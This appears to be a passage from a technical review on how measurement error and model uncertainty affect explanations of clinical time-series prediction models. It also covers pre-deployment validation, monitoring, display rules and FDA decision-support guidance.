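He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that recommends insulin doses based on changing readings. Junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately with its help. Senior clinicians were hardly more accurate, but both groups felt more confident. The gain in accuracy could come from the recommended dose as well as from the explanation.

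Unusually, the researchers had three specialists review that system's explanations repeatedly, and added mathematical penalties for explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge until the specialists were satisfied. This makes the explanations easier to accept, but can make them less faithful to the model. Suppose the model had wrongly learned to lower the insulin dose when glucose rises. The penalties could make the explanation show high glucose as a reason to raise the dose, so the doctor would see a sensible reason beside a wrong dose. Junior clinicians, who gained most from the system, would probably be the least likely to notice.

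## Which methods show or reduce the uncertainty of an explanation?

A clinician who sees lactate ranked first in an explanation can't tell whether it would rank first again with a second blood sample. Laboratories know roughly how large their measurement errors are, so software could estimate how much errors of that size would change the explanation. Few published methods do this. Most either measure how much explanations vary between models or make explanations steadier without estimating how uncertain they are.

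### Simulating the measurement error

Measurement scientists have a standard procedure for this kind of problem. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the international guide on measurement uncertainty, describes Monte Carlo propagation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs and examines the spread of the results. For a clinical model, the steps would be:

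1. Write down an error model for each input: the size of its random error, how closely the errors of neighbouring readings agree, and any error that all readings share.
2. Draw one plausible series for the patient by adding random errors to the recorded readings.
3. Run the whole chain on that series, including the software that fills gaps, the model and the explanation method.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
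5. Report a range for each share that covers 95% of the results, how often each reading ranked first, and how often the alarm sounded.

The size of the error in step 1 depends on what the hospital wants to know. Analytical variation alone shows whether a second analysis of the same tube would give the same explanation. Adding within-subject biological variation shows whether a new sample would. With the combined spreads assumed earlier, the toy model's chart would look like this:

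| Reading | Share | 95% range | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +8 | 4.4 to 11.6 | 76% |
| Mean arterial pressure | +6 | 2.1 to 9.9 | 23% |
| Creatinine | +4 | 2.6 to 5.4 | under 1% |

The last column needs all three shares from the same draw. This slightly extends the published procedure, which JCGM describes for calculations with a single output.

Sensor readings need errors that are correlated over time. A simple way to draw them is

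$$e_t=\rho\,e_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma z_t$$

where $z_t$ is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1. Each error keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one, and the second term adds just enough new error to hold the standard deviation at $\sigma$. ISO/IEC (2008), the same procedure as an international standard, allows such dependent inputs if the user specifies their joint distribution.

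Ignoring the correlation between measurement errors can make an explanation look far more certain than it is. Suppose a model uses the average of the last twelve five-minute pressure readings, each with an error of 4 mmHg. The average has an error of 1.2 mmHg if the errors are independent, but 3.3 mmHg if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9. In the second case, the true range for the pressure's share of the prediction is almost three times as wide as the range calculated by assuming independence.

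Carried-forward values need similar care. If the simulation adds errors before the software fills the grid, the single lactate result gets one error, which the software copies into all 48 cells. If it adds them afterwards, each cell gets its own error, as if lactate had been measured every five minutes, and the 48 errors largely cancel in any average.

### Three answers from the same two numbers

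Suppose a chart shows contributions of 0.50 and 0.40 for two readings, each with independent noise of 0.10, and nothing else is known about them. The simulation ranks the second reading higher in about 24% of draws, so the probability that its true contribution is larger is about 24%. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of ranking errors, which started from the true contributions instead of the measured ones.

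| Question | Noise in the gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Is the true order reversed? | 0.14 | 24% |
| Would one repeat measurement reverse the order? | 0.20 | 31% |
| Is the true order reversed, if 0.50 and 0.40 are averages of three independent readings? | 0.08 | 11% |

A repeat measurement reverses the order more often because it adds its own error to the error in the first measurement. The 31% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know whether tomorrow's chart will match today's. A doctor deciding which reading matters more in this patient needs the true order, so the relevant figure for her is 24%, or 11% if she can wait for two more measurements.

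All three figures change if the estimate also uses data from similar patients. If both contributions vary around the same average in those patients, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best estimate of the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05, because a large measured gap is partly due to chance. The probability that the true order is reversed rises from 24% to 31%, and the probability that a repeat reverses it from 31% to 39%. If the first reading instead contributes 0.30 on average in similar patients and the second 0.40, the best estimates for this patient are equal, and both orders are equally likely.

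The simulation can't detect the effect of bias. Suppose a faulty device makes the second contribution 0.15 too low every time. The probability that the true order is reversed is then 64%, but the simulated probability is still 24%. Averaging three readings lowers the simulated probability to 11% but raises the actual one to 73%, because averaging reduces random noise and leaves the bias unchanged.

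If the hospital knows that a bias is possible but not its size or direction, it can draw one random offset per simulated series and add it to every reading from that device. With an offset of typical size 0.10 in each contribution, the probability of a reversed order is 31% for single readings and 27% for averages of three. Averaging more readings never lowers the probability below 24%. These probabilities account for the possible bias, but somebody has to estimate how large it might be.

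### Draws, running time and a shortcut

The simulation itself adds a little uncertainty. With 500 draws, an estimate of 24% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough for use on a ward. Running time is a bigger problem. Fan and colleagues estimated that SHAP takes 8 seconds per patient, so 500 draws would take over an hour for each patient. A gradient method or a small tree model could be much faster.

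A formula can replace the simulation when the explanation changes smoothly. If $\Sigma_x$ contains the variances and covariances of the input errors, and $J$ the slopes of the shares with respect to the inputs, then

$$\Sigma_\phi\approx J\,\Sigma_x\,J^{\top}$$

gives the variances and covariances of the shares. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) compares analytical estimates of this general kind with empirical ones based on repeated perturbation, for uncertainty in the inputs and in the model's parameters. It finds that explanation methods often fail to propagate uncertainties reliably.

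Thresholds are one place where the formula fails. In the small decision tree from the third section, a patient with a lactate of 2.05 had a blood pressure share of 10.5 points, which dropped to zero when lactate fell below 2.0. At 2.05 every slope is zero, so the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. But in a simulation with 8% noise in lactate alone, blood pressure loses its share in 38% of draws.

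### How much do the models disagree?

Simulating measurement error changes the readings but not the model, and another training run might have produced a model that uses different readings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series* (2020), Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights and combined them into an ensemble. Each network gives every time step a relevance score between 0 and 1. The ensemble reports the average score for each time step and uses the standard deviation across the ten networks as a measure of uncertainty.

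One test of ensembles used a public set of 200 single heartbeats, some from patients with a heart attack. The explanations of two separately trained networks shared on average 57% of their five most relevant time steps, compared with 82% for two ensembles of ten networks. The ensembles were hardly better at recognising heart attacks, finding 76% of them compared with 74% for single networks. On artificial series with nine steps known to be relevant, a single network's nine top-ranked steps included 70% of them, and an ensemble's included 74%. Ensembles therefore made explanations considerably more consistent and slightly more accurate.

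Wickstrøm and colleagues also propose hiding uncertain scores. For one patient with an infection after gut surgery, the ensemble at first highlighted several stretches of her measurements of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. After filtering, only the rise around days 12 and 13 remained, which fits the usual course of such infections. The filter hides every time step whose standard deviation across the ten networks is at or above that patient's average. It therefore hides some steps even when the networks almost agree, and keeps some even when they disagree at every step. A fixed limit would avoid this, but someone would have to choose it.

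An ensemble takes more computation than a single model because it requires training and running ten networks. The ensemble must also make the prediction, because an explanation averaged over ten networks would not be faithful to a single one.

The larger limitation is that all ten networks receive the same readings. If the laboratory mixed up two tubes on day 12, the networks could agree perfectly about a result that belongs to somebody else. A hospital can estimate both kinds of uncertainty by running the Monte Carlo simulation on each network. The total variance of a share is then the average variance within a network plus the variance between networks:

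$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi)=E_m\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\phi\mid m)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_m\bigl(E[\phi\mid m]\bigr)$$

If lactate's share has a standard deviation of 1.8 points from measurement noise and 1.5 points from differences between the networks, the total standard deviation is 2.3 points. An ensemble alone would capture only the 1.5 points.

Dropout produces a set of varied models with less computation. It switches off random parts of one trained network, so each run uses a slightly different version. In *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) apply it to learned masks, which mark the cells of the grid that a prediction needs. Repeated runs give the average and spread of each cell's importance, and Yadav and Subbian suggest prioritising cells with high importance and low spread. They describe the result as uncertainty about the model, so it does not show how an error in the patient's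 lactate measurement would change the mask.

The training procedure also penalises variance in the masks, because the random runs would otherwise be inconsistent. A small spread is therefore harder to interpret, since the versions of the network may agree either because the data clearly support that cell or because the penalty made their masks more similar. Comparing the reported spread with the disagreement between retrained models would help distinguish these causes.

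*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, 2026) found that randomly switching off individual connections in a model (dropconnect) did better than dropout on most of eight measures of explanation quality. The tests used images and tables, not time series, and the slightly different task of finding which inputs make a *prediction* uncertain. Gradient-based methods did better than methods that perturb the inputs on one of the measures, conveyance, which tests whether a deliberate increase in the model's uncertainty reaches the attributions.

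Finding the source of a prediction's uncertainty can help staff decide what to measure next. Liu and Srivastava (2024) use Shapley values to divide the variance of a prediction among measurements. They consider a measurement useful if it makes the prediction less uncertain. In the toy model, the noise in the score has a variance of 7.9, of which blood pressure accounts for 51%, lactate for 43% and creatinine for 6%. Repeating the blood pressure reading would therefore reduce the noise most, even though lactate contributes most to the score itself.

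A developer choosing inputs needs to know how reliable a ranking of variables is across many patients. *RoSHAP* (2026) examines the full distribution of SHAP values across samples and resampled data sets instead of only their average, which can hide a variable that matters greatly in just a few patients. The width of this distribution reflects differences between patients as well as between training runs, so it is not an error range for one patient's SHAP values.

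### Explanations designed to be steadier

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations change little when the inputs do. Li, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series*, did this for a model that predicts complications from measurements taken during surgery. Beside the main network $f$, a second network $g$ approximates the prediction as a weighted sum, with weights $\theta$ that can differ from patient to patient:

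$$f(z)\approx g(z)=\sum_i\theta_i(z)\,z_i$$

Here $z$ is a condensed version of the readings, and the software can map each contribution back to the original data. In training, one penalty makes the weights match the slopes of the main network, which keeps the explanation faithful. Another penalises weights that change sharply between similar inputs, which keeps the explanation stable.

They measured stability by the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, so a lower score means a more stable explanation. Their model scored 3.5, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 12.4 for LIME. It also did best on a deletion test, and it predicted complications at least as well as the alternatives in records from up to 111,888 operations. These results suggest that explanations can be made more stable without making predictions less accurate.

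Some of the figures are less convincing. The squared difference between the summed contributions and the predicted probability averaged 0.233, a typical gap of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing 0.5 would give a gap of at most 0.50. The other methods had even larger gaps, but the comparison is unfair to integrated gradients, because its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction, not to the prediction itself. The stability scores also depend on the scale of the contributions, as the Explanation Reliability Index does.

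Stable weights do not guarantee a stable ranking. The toy model's weights never change, so a penalty on changing weights would have no effect on it. Noise in the readings still moves lactate out of first place in about a quarter of repeats. The penalty can prevent jumps like the one in the decision tree, but it can't reduce the ordinary noise that passes through a smooth model.

### Explaining the latest change

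A predicted risk of 40% means something different for a patient who was at 10% an hour ago than for one who was at 70%. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) therefore explains how the newest readings changed the prediction. It computes the prediction with and without these readings, usually carrying the previous values forward to replace them. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the newly measured variables, with a random sample of orderings of the variables to save time.

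On two intensive-care tasks, the paper reports scores up to 62% better than earlier methods and running times 33% shorter. The scores come from deletion tests introduced in the same paper. It does not test how measurement noise affects the result.

In a model like the toy one, taking the difference between two samples cancels constant errors, such as those from a misplaced pressure sensor, but combines the samples' random errors. The noise in lactate's share rises from 1.8 points for the score to 2.6 points for the change in score. Small changes are therefore the hardest to explain reliably, and most changes in a fairly stable patient are small.

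Such a chart can also fail to show a steady abnormality. If the patient's lactate was 2.3 four hours ago and the new result is again 2.3, carrying the old value forward gives the same prediction as using the new one, so lactate's share is zero. That is correct for the change in predicted risk, but a doctor who sees only this chart might not realise that lactate is still the largest contributor to the total risk.

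### A noise test for counterfactuals

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one method for producing both attributions and counterfactuals. An information bottleneck keeps as little of the series as possible while preserving the prediction. A second network fills in the rest with realistic values, so the model doesn't have to classify a series unlike any in its training data. For a counterfactual, the method can change only the parts the attribution marked as important.

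The method scored 0.66 out of 1 for combined precision and recall in locating the relevant parts of electrocardiograms, compared with 0.42 for integrated gradients. Training takes 3 to 15 minutes for each split of the data, but once trained, the method was about 75 times faster than integrated gradients on brain recordings. This speed could make it practical to repeat an explanation hundreds of times with simulated measurement error.

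In the published noise test, Zheng and colleagues added noise to random time steps of finished counterfactuals from two artificial data sets. The model still gave the intended class more than 80% of the time, even with noise in half of the steps. The test did not check whether noisy measurements change the explanation itself. A test for clinical use would add realistic noise to the patient's readings before the software computed the explanation, then check whether the explanation marked the same parts.

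How well a counterfactual withstands this kind of noise probably depends largely on how far it lies beyond the decision boundary. In the toy model, lowering lactate to 1.5 is the smallest change that silences the alarm, and it brings the score to exactly 30. Noise would turn the alarm back on about half the time. A lactate of 1.0 brings the score down to 25, and the alarm would stay silent in more than 95% of repeats. The usual search for the smallest change therefore finds the counterfactual that noise overturns most easily. The smallest change that silences the alarm in, say, 95% of repeats would be more useful to a doctor.

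### Estimating the patient's state first

A model can treat each reading as a noisy measurement of the patient's hidden state rather than as the exact value. Suppose her earlier readings give an estimate of about 1.6 mmol/L for her current lactate, with an uncertainty of 0.3, and the laboratory then reports 2.3, with an error of 0.18. Weighting each value by its precision gives a combined estimate of 2.1, which reduces lactate's share in the toy model from 8 points to about 6.

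Aslanimoghanloo, ElGazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations*, use neural networks for a more general version. The hidden state $x$ follows

$$dx=\mu(x,u)\,dt+\sigma(x,u)\,dW$$

where $u$ is the treatment, $\mu$ the expected change, and $\sigma\,dW$ random change in the patient. The readings are noisy observations of $x$. This separates real fluctuation from measurement error, provided that the model has learned the size of each correctly.

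In an experiment on simulated lung cancer, three models estimated the size of a tumour that none of them observed directly. When the disease had little random variation, an ordinary LSTM had a smaller error than the new model (3.1 against 4.7). When the disease had a lot of random variation, the new model had the smaller error (7.8 against 13.0). The experiment changed the randomness of the disease, not the size of the measurement error.

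On real intensive-care records, the three models were almost equally accurate. For heart rate over the next 24 hours, the standardised error was 0.819 for the new model and 0.820 for the LSTM. The LSTM predicted mean arterial pressure slightly better. Aslanimoghanloo and colleagues acknowledge that their model is harder to train and takes more computation.

They tested forecasts, not explanations. A hidden state makes explanations harder in one respect, because its value, such as the 2.1, is estimated rather than measured. If the chart attributes the prediction to "lactate", the doctor can't see that part of the estimate came from earlier readings, so the software should trace the attribution back to the actual samples and their times. In a neural network, the hidden state may not have a medical name.

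The methods address different sources of uncertainty:

| Method | Error in the readings | Uncertainty about the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo propagation | Estimates its effect | No | Hundreds of explanations per patient |
| Ensemble of networks | No | Estimates it | Several models to train and run |
| Masks with dropout | No | Estimates it | Repeated runs for each patient |
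| Stability penalty | Limits sudden jumps | No | A specially trained model |
| Attribution of the latest change | No | No | New calculation with each reading |
| Information bottleneck | No | No | Extra networks to train |
| Hidden-state model | Reduces its effect | No | Slow and difficult training |

A "no" means the published method doesn't estimate or reduce that uncertainty. Monte Carlo propagation can be added to any of the other methods that runs fast enough.

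### Simple rules for the display

Explanations can be improved without a new model by leaving out changes smaller than the reference change value. With the 14% threshold for creatinine, software could display "creatinine has risen" when the level rises from 88 to 102 µmol/L, but not when it rises from 88 to 92.

The rule should compare each result with both a baseline and the previous result, so that it catches a slow, steady climb. Even then, it would leave out many real but small rises.

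Hiding a small change can also make the explanation less faithful. If the model raised the risk because creatinine went from 88 to 92, the doctor should be able to see that. It seems better to print "creatinine up 5%, within expected variation" than to leave the change out, because she then knows that the model used the change and that it may be only weak evidence about the patient.

A similar rule can mark ties between shares. In the toy model, the gap between lactate and blood pressure is only 2 points and would have to reach about 5.3 to exceed the noise, so the software could call the two "about equal" instead of ranking them. This is harder with more readings. Blood pressure is also about equal to creatinine, but lactate is just far enough ahead of creatinine to count as larger, so the three can't be sorted cleanly into groups of equal shares. Showing the range for each share avoids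 this problem.

### What smoothing costs in a sudden deterioration

Averaging several readings steadies both the prediction and the explanation, but it can hide a patient's collapse. The delay is easy to calculate. If a value falls suddenly from $x_0$ to $x_1$, an average of the last $n$ readings reaches an alarm limit $c$ after

$$k=\left\lceil n\,\frac{x_0-c}{x_0-x_1}\right\rceil$$

new readings, where the brackets mean rounding up. Without averaging, the first new reading is enough, so the extra delay is $k-1$ intervals.

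Take a mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg, a limit of 65, a reading every five minutes and an error of 4 mmHg in each. The delays below ignore noise:

| Readings averaged | Noise, independent errors | Noise, correlation of 0.9 | Extra delay, fall to 57 | Extra delay, fall to 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | none | none |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5 min | 10 min |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 15 min | 20 min |
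| 12 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 30 min | 45 min |

The objection to smoothing is therefore serious for long averages, especially when errors are correlated. Averaging over an hour delays the alarm by 30 to 45 minutes, yet removes less than a fifth of the noise if the errors are correlated. A short average can be worthwhile if the errors are independent. In a stable patient at 75 mmHg, noise would push a single reading to the limit about twice a day. An average of three readings would almost never reach it, but would delay the alarm by 5 to 10 minutes.

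Laboratory results are too infrequent for averaging. Suppose staff measure lactate every four hours and it rises suddenly from 1.2 to 2.6 mmol/L. The average of the last three results is still below the warning threshold of 2.0 at the first high measurement, so the warning comes four hours late.

The explanation is also misleading during the delay. At the first reading after the fall to 57 mmHg, the average of six readings is still 72. The toy model would give blood pressure a share of 3 points, compared with 10.5 for the unsmoothed reading, and lactate would stay at the top of the chart. Smoothing only the explanation would not solve the problem, because the chart would then describe readings that the alarm had not used.

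A median works better for sudden changes. The median of three readings filters out a single false spike, such as one from flushing the line. It shows a real fall at the second reading after the fall starts, whatever its size, so the extra delay is always five minutes.

Another option is to stop averaging when a reading differs from the last one by more than noise is likely to explain, here about 11 mmHg. A true fall from 75 to 57 mmHg would pass that test at the first reading about 89% of the time. If errors are independent, noise alone would also produce a fall that passes the test about seven times a day. Requiring the next reading to confirm the fall would reduce this to a little over once a day, but would again add a five-minute delay.

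## What should be checked before and after such a system is deployed?

Some researchers think it would be safer for hospitals to use clinical models without showing explanations of their outputs. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, because clinicians usually can't tell when an explanation is wrong. They recommend thorough validation instead, testing the model's outputs on patients from the hospital that developed it and from other hospitals.

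Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can use both explanations and validation. They agree that explanations can't replace validation, but argue that because trials are slow and expensive, developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial starts. A model can also become unreliable after validation if the incoming data change, and a clinician who sees an odd explanation can report it. Critics compare opaque models to effective drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare them to radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because they can fail in ways that someone has to control.

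The two sides agree that explanations are useful to developers but disagree about their use at the bedside. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations are easier to check for health records than for images, because a clinician knows what a glucose result means but can't interpret a single pixel. This argument is less convincing for time series. An explanation may assign importance to INR because someone ordered the test, or to a lactate value that software carried forward for hours.

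Validation is a reliable guide only if future patients and measurements resemble those in the validation study. Even then, knowing that a model is right for 90% of patients doesn't identify the other 10%. Bedside explanations can help clinicians catch errors only if wrong outputs come with odd explanations more often than right outputs do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alarms are false, and the explanation looks odd for 40% of the false alarms and 20% of the true ones. A clinician who ignored every alarm with an odd explanation would avoid 40 false alarms but miss 180 true ones. If she instead repeated the blood pressure reading each time, she would find one false alarm for every five or six repeats, which might be worth the effort. The user studies described earlier did not measure how often explanations look odd for wrong and right outputs.

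Explanations are more likely to help when the user knows something that the model doesn't. *To explain or not to explain?* discusses a system that recognises cardiac arrest from emergency calls. The system misses fewer cases than human dispatchers but raises more false alarms. Dispatchers who see the reason for each alarm might be able to rule out some of the false ones.

Another objection is that no short explanation can represent a model with millions of parameters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the rebuttal that the ideal gas law also leaves out almost everything about a gas but still explains how gases behave. For most explanations of clinical models, though, nobody has worked out under which conditions they fail and by how much, as physicists have for the gas law.

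It seems reasonable to require validation for every model and to show explanations only if they pass separate tests. Cinà and colleagues suggest that regulators ask developers to justify their choice of explanation method rather than prescribe a particular one.

### What the published checklists ask for

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed checklist for explanations, CLIX-M, in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*. It has 14 items and draws on a qualitative study of ethical risks in clinical AI. Developers using it state the purpose of an explanation and have clinicians rate its relevance, coherence and usefulness for action on four-point scales. Other items cover correctness, confidence, consistency, causal validity, fairness and limitations.

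The item on correctness covers the fraction of explanations that match the right answer, where one exists. It doesn't clearly separate what is true of the model from what is true of the patient. In the earlier regression example, where noise moved weight from breathing to the pulse, a faithful explanation would show that the model relies on the pulse and would score badly against the physiology, while a false explanation that credited only breathing would score well.

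Under confidence, Brankovic and colleagues note that explanations can be sensitive to altered inputs, data errors and unstable models. They recommend that developers measure this by resampling the data, for example 70% at a time, and recomputing the importance of each input across all patients, or by retraining the model with different random seeds and subsamples. Neither method changes one patient's readings by a realistic measurement error. The consistency item doesn't cover such errors either, because it concerns whether *identical* inputs lead to consistent explanations, and two blood samples from the same patient are rarely identical.

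Brankovic and colleagues also advise showing clinicians only highly relevant variables that they can act on. Length of stay, for example, may predict deterioration, but no doctor can change how long a patient has already been in hospital. Leaving it out shortens the chart but could mislead readers. If a patient's score was 18 points above average and length of stay accounted for 10 of them, the chart would explain only 8. Adding a line that reads "other factors: +10" would account for the rest. They call the checklist provisional and plan to refine it with a wider group of experts.

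Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, authors should define each input, say how and when they measured it, and report how well the model predicts. Brankovic and colleagues find that the checklist doesn't fully address how to evaluate explanations or use them in practice. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 checklist for small-scale studies of decision support systems in real care, researchers should report how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, how the system presented its outputs, and why users departed from its recommendations. Neither checklist covers whether an explanation would hold if the measurements were repeated.

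Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, add a test of explanation stability to TRIPOD+AI. Developers repeat the SHAP analysis on, for example, 1,000 random resamples of the data or with several random seeds. A model fails if its most influential inputs change direction or shift substantially in rank, though the paper sets no numerical limit. This test would not detect the error in the regression example, because with enough patients the pulse would get nearly the same wrong weight in every resample. Zhang and colleagues also propose checking whether the influential inputs make medical sense. The pulse would probably pass, since a fast pulse is a plausible sign of illness.

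A proposal from laboratory medicine comes closest to dealing with measurement noise. In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, Li and Plebani (2026) propose a digital dossier for each model that would let an auditor reconstruct how a laboratory result became a model output. For each laboratory input, the dossier would list the substance, unit, measurement procedure, platform, calibration status, reference interval and any available information on measurement uncertainty. It would also state whether results from different methods are traceable to a common reference or have only been made to agree approximately.

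Li and Plebani also suggest using Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how laboratory uncertainty contributes to uncertainty in a model's output. They don't extend this to explanations, and they treat SHAP and LIME as one part of a larger body of evidence. But a dossier of this kind would contain most of the laboratory information a developer needs to simulate how noise affects an explanation.

### Tests before launch

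Developers should write down whether an explanation is meant to be true of the model, to hold when measurements are repeated, or to be true of the patient. Developers using CLIX-M state an explanation's purpose, but this three-way distinction comes from the evidence in earlier sections. Each claim needs its own test. For example, a claim about the model fails if the explanation does no better than a random ranking in a deletion test. A chart also fails if its heading goes beyond what the tests support, such as "causes of this patient's risk" above a list that has passed only a deletion test.

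**The error of every input should be listed.** Li and Plebani's dossier provides the list for laboratory results. For sensors, the list should also include the delay of a glucose sensor, how long errors in a pressure line persist, and the known bias of an oximeter on dark skin. It should also include which event each time stamp records and how the software fills gaps in the data. The check fails if an important entry is blank. For example, nobody can tell how large the errors in creatinine results are without knowing whether the training data contain results from one method or two.

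The evidence also supports running the paired-measurement study proposed earlier, which repeats each measurement and counts how often the top-ranked reading changes while the alarm stays the same. The hospital has to choose an acceptable rate in advance. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 10%, it could accept at most 11 changes in 200 pairs, because with 12 the 95% interval extends past 10%. Simulating the noise is cheaper, but it can replace repeat measurements only if the list of input errors is right.

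CLIX-M and Zhang and colleagues both propose retraining the model as a check, mainly on rankings across all patients. A bedside chart needs a stricter version, in which the developer compares the explanations that equally accurate models give for the same patient. The system fails this test if the explanations often highlight readings with different medical meanings. Brankovic and colleagues reasonably treat some disagreements as harmless. If one explanation highlights the respiratory rate and another highlights the oxygen flow, both point to the lungs.

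**Explanations should be compared across devices, sites and patient groups.** Li and Plebani ask for validation at independent sites and a local check before use, because a model trained on one analyser may perform worse on another. The evidence on biased devices is a reason to check explanations in the same way. A laboratory could run leftover samples on two analysers, enter both sets of results into the model and compare the explanations. For the toy patient with a creatinine of 140 µmol/L, a 1.7% difference between methods changes creatinine's share by 0.24 points, well below the ordinary noise of 0.7 points. The oximeter bias in the earlier example would fail this check, because it shifted the oxygen share by 3 points depending on skin colour.

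**Tests should include wrong explanations.** Most of the experiments described earlier altered the advice but did not show what the explanation contributed. A better test would combine right and wrong outputs with right and wrong explanations, including two kinds of wrong explanation. One would be false about the model, such as a chart that swaps the shares of two readings. The other would be true of the model but based on a bad reading, such as a blood pressure from a sensor that has slipped below the heart. The display fails if clinicians accept wrong outputs more often with the explanation than without it, or if they never question the bad reading.

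Such a test needs more participants than most studies have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% in how often participants accept wrong outputs, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions in each group.

### Silent running and monitoring

Before launch, hospitals often run a model on live data without showing anyone the results. This reveals problems that a cleaned research database can hide, such as late results and laboratory corrections. To test the explanations too, the software should save each explanation chart as it would have appeared at the time, then recompute it once all corrections have arrived. If the top-ranked reading often turns out to be a haemolysed sample, a duplicate or a value that nobody measured, the explanations aren't ready for clinicians.

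A silent run is also the last chance to compare predictions with outcomes that the system hasn't influenced. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with an alarm would deteriorate without intervention, and after launch clinicians prevent half of these cases by acting on the alarms. Only 20 of the 100 then deteriorate, so the model looks half as accurate even though its predictions are no worse. A silent run can't show how clinicians will react to the explanations, so it doesn't replace the user tests.

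Li and Plebani recommend monitoring more than accuracy after launch. Hospitals should check whether the incoming data, the amount of missing data or the number of alarms has changed, and whether predicted risks still match observed ones. Frequent overrides and poor results in one patient group are also warning signs. Each release should have a fixed version number, and the developer should reassess the model after any retraining or any change to its thresholds or how inputs enter it.

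Their list doesn't include changes in the explanations, but these are easy to monitor. Suppose a new laboratory method raises every creatinine result by 5 µmol/L. In the toy model, each patient's creatinine share rises by 0.5 points, which nobody would notice on a single chart. Monthly averages could reveal the shift if there are enough patients. If shares vary between patients with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of 0.18 points with 1,000 patients a month, small enough to detect the shift. With 100 patients a month, the standard error is 0.57 points, which is larger than the shift itself. The average can also change because the hospital is admitting sicker patients, so the laboratory should check its quality-control samples before concluding that the method caused the change.

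### When to withhold an explanation

An unstable explanation doesn't always mean an unreliable alarm. In the toy model, repeat measurements often changed the top-ranked reading but almost never turned off the alarm. Software should therefore decide separately whether to show the output and whether to show its explanation. The following rules follow from the evidence in earlier sections, and their limits are only suggestions:

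| Situation | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The top reading would stay first in fewer than 80% of repeats | Show | List the main readings without ranking them |
| The top-ranked value is old or filled in by software | Show, if the model passed tests with such values | Show, with the time of the last real measurement |
| The method failed the deletion test for this model | Show, if the model passed validation | Withhold |
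| Two doses have nearly equal estimated benefit | Show both doses | State that the evidence doesn't favour either |
| An important reading is impossible or may belong to someone else | Withhold and ask for a new measurement | Withhold |

Under the 80% rule, the toy patient's chart would list lactate, blood pressure and creatinine without ranking them, because lactate ranks first in only 76% of simulated repeats. A hospital could choose a stricter limit for a chart that doctors use to select treatments than for one that only prompts them to visit the patient.

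Clinicians may take a missing explanation as a sign that the alarm itself is doubtful. The software can reduce that risk by giving the reason, for example "alarm unlikely to change on repeat; contributing readings too close to rank". Withholding an output is also risky, because the patient may be deteriorating while a nurse repeats the measurement. The display should therefore show that the model can't currently assess the patient, so that clinicians don't mistake the missing output for a low risk.

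### US rules on independent review

US law gives some developers a reason to show how their software reached a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from diagnostic and monitoring equipment. It must use medical information, such as test results or guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. And it must let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

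FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the four criteria, which are set in law. The guidance itself is not legally binding. The version of 29 January 2026 made a minor correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance.

Time-series models often fail the criterion on signals and patterns. FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal or from a system that acquires signals. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. FDA acknowledges that there is a continuum between the two and gives examples:

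| Software | FDA's view |
|---|---|
| Uses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate to warn of deterioration | Device |
| Uses repeated troponin results over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack | Device |
| Detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm | Device |
| Interprets daily blood chemistry and lists several options for intravenous fluids | Exempt, if it also allows independent review |

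The sepsis alarm is a device even without a pattern, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that people over-rely on automated advice more when they have to act fast. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. But most of the alarms discussed in earlier sections would clearly be devices, and no explanation would exempt them.

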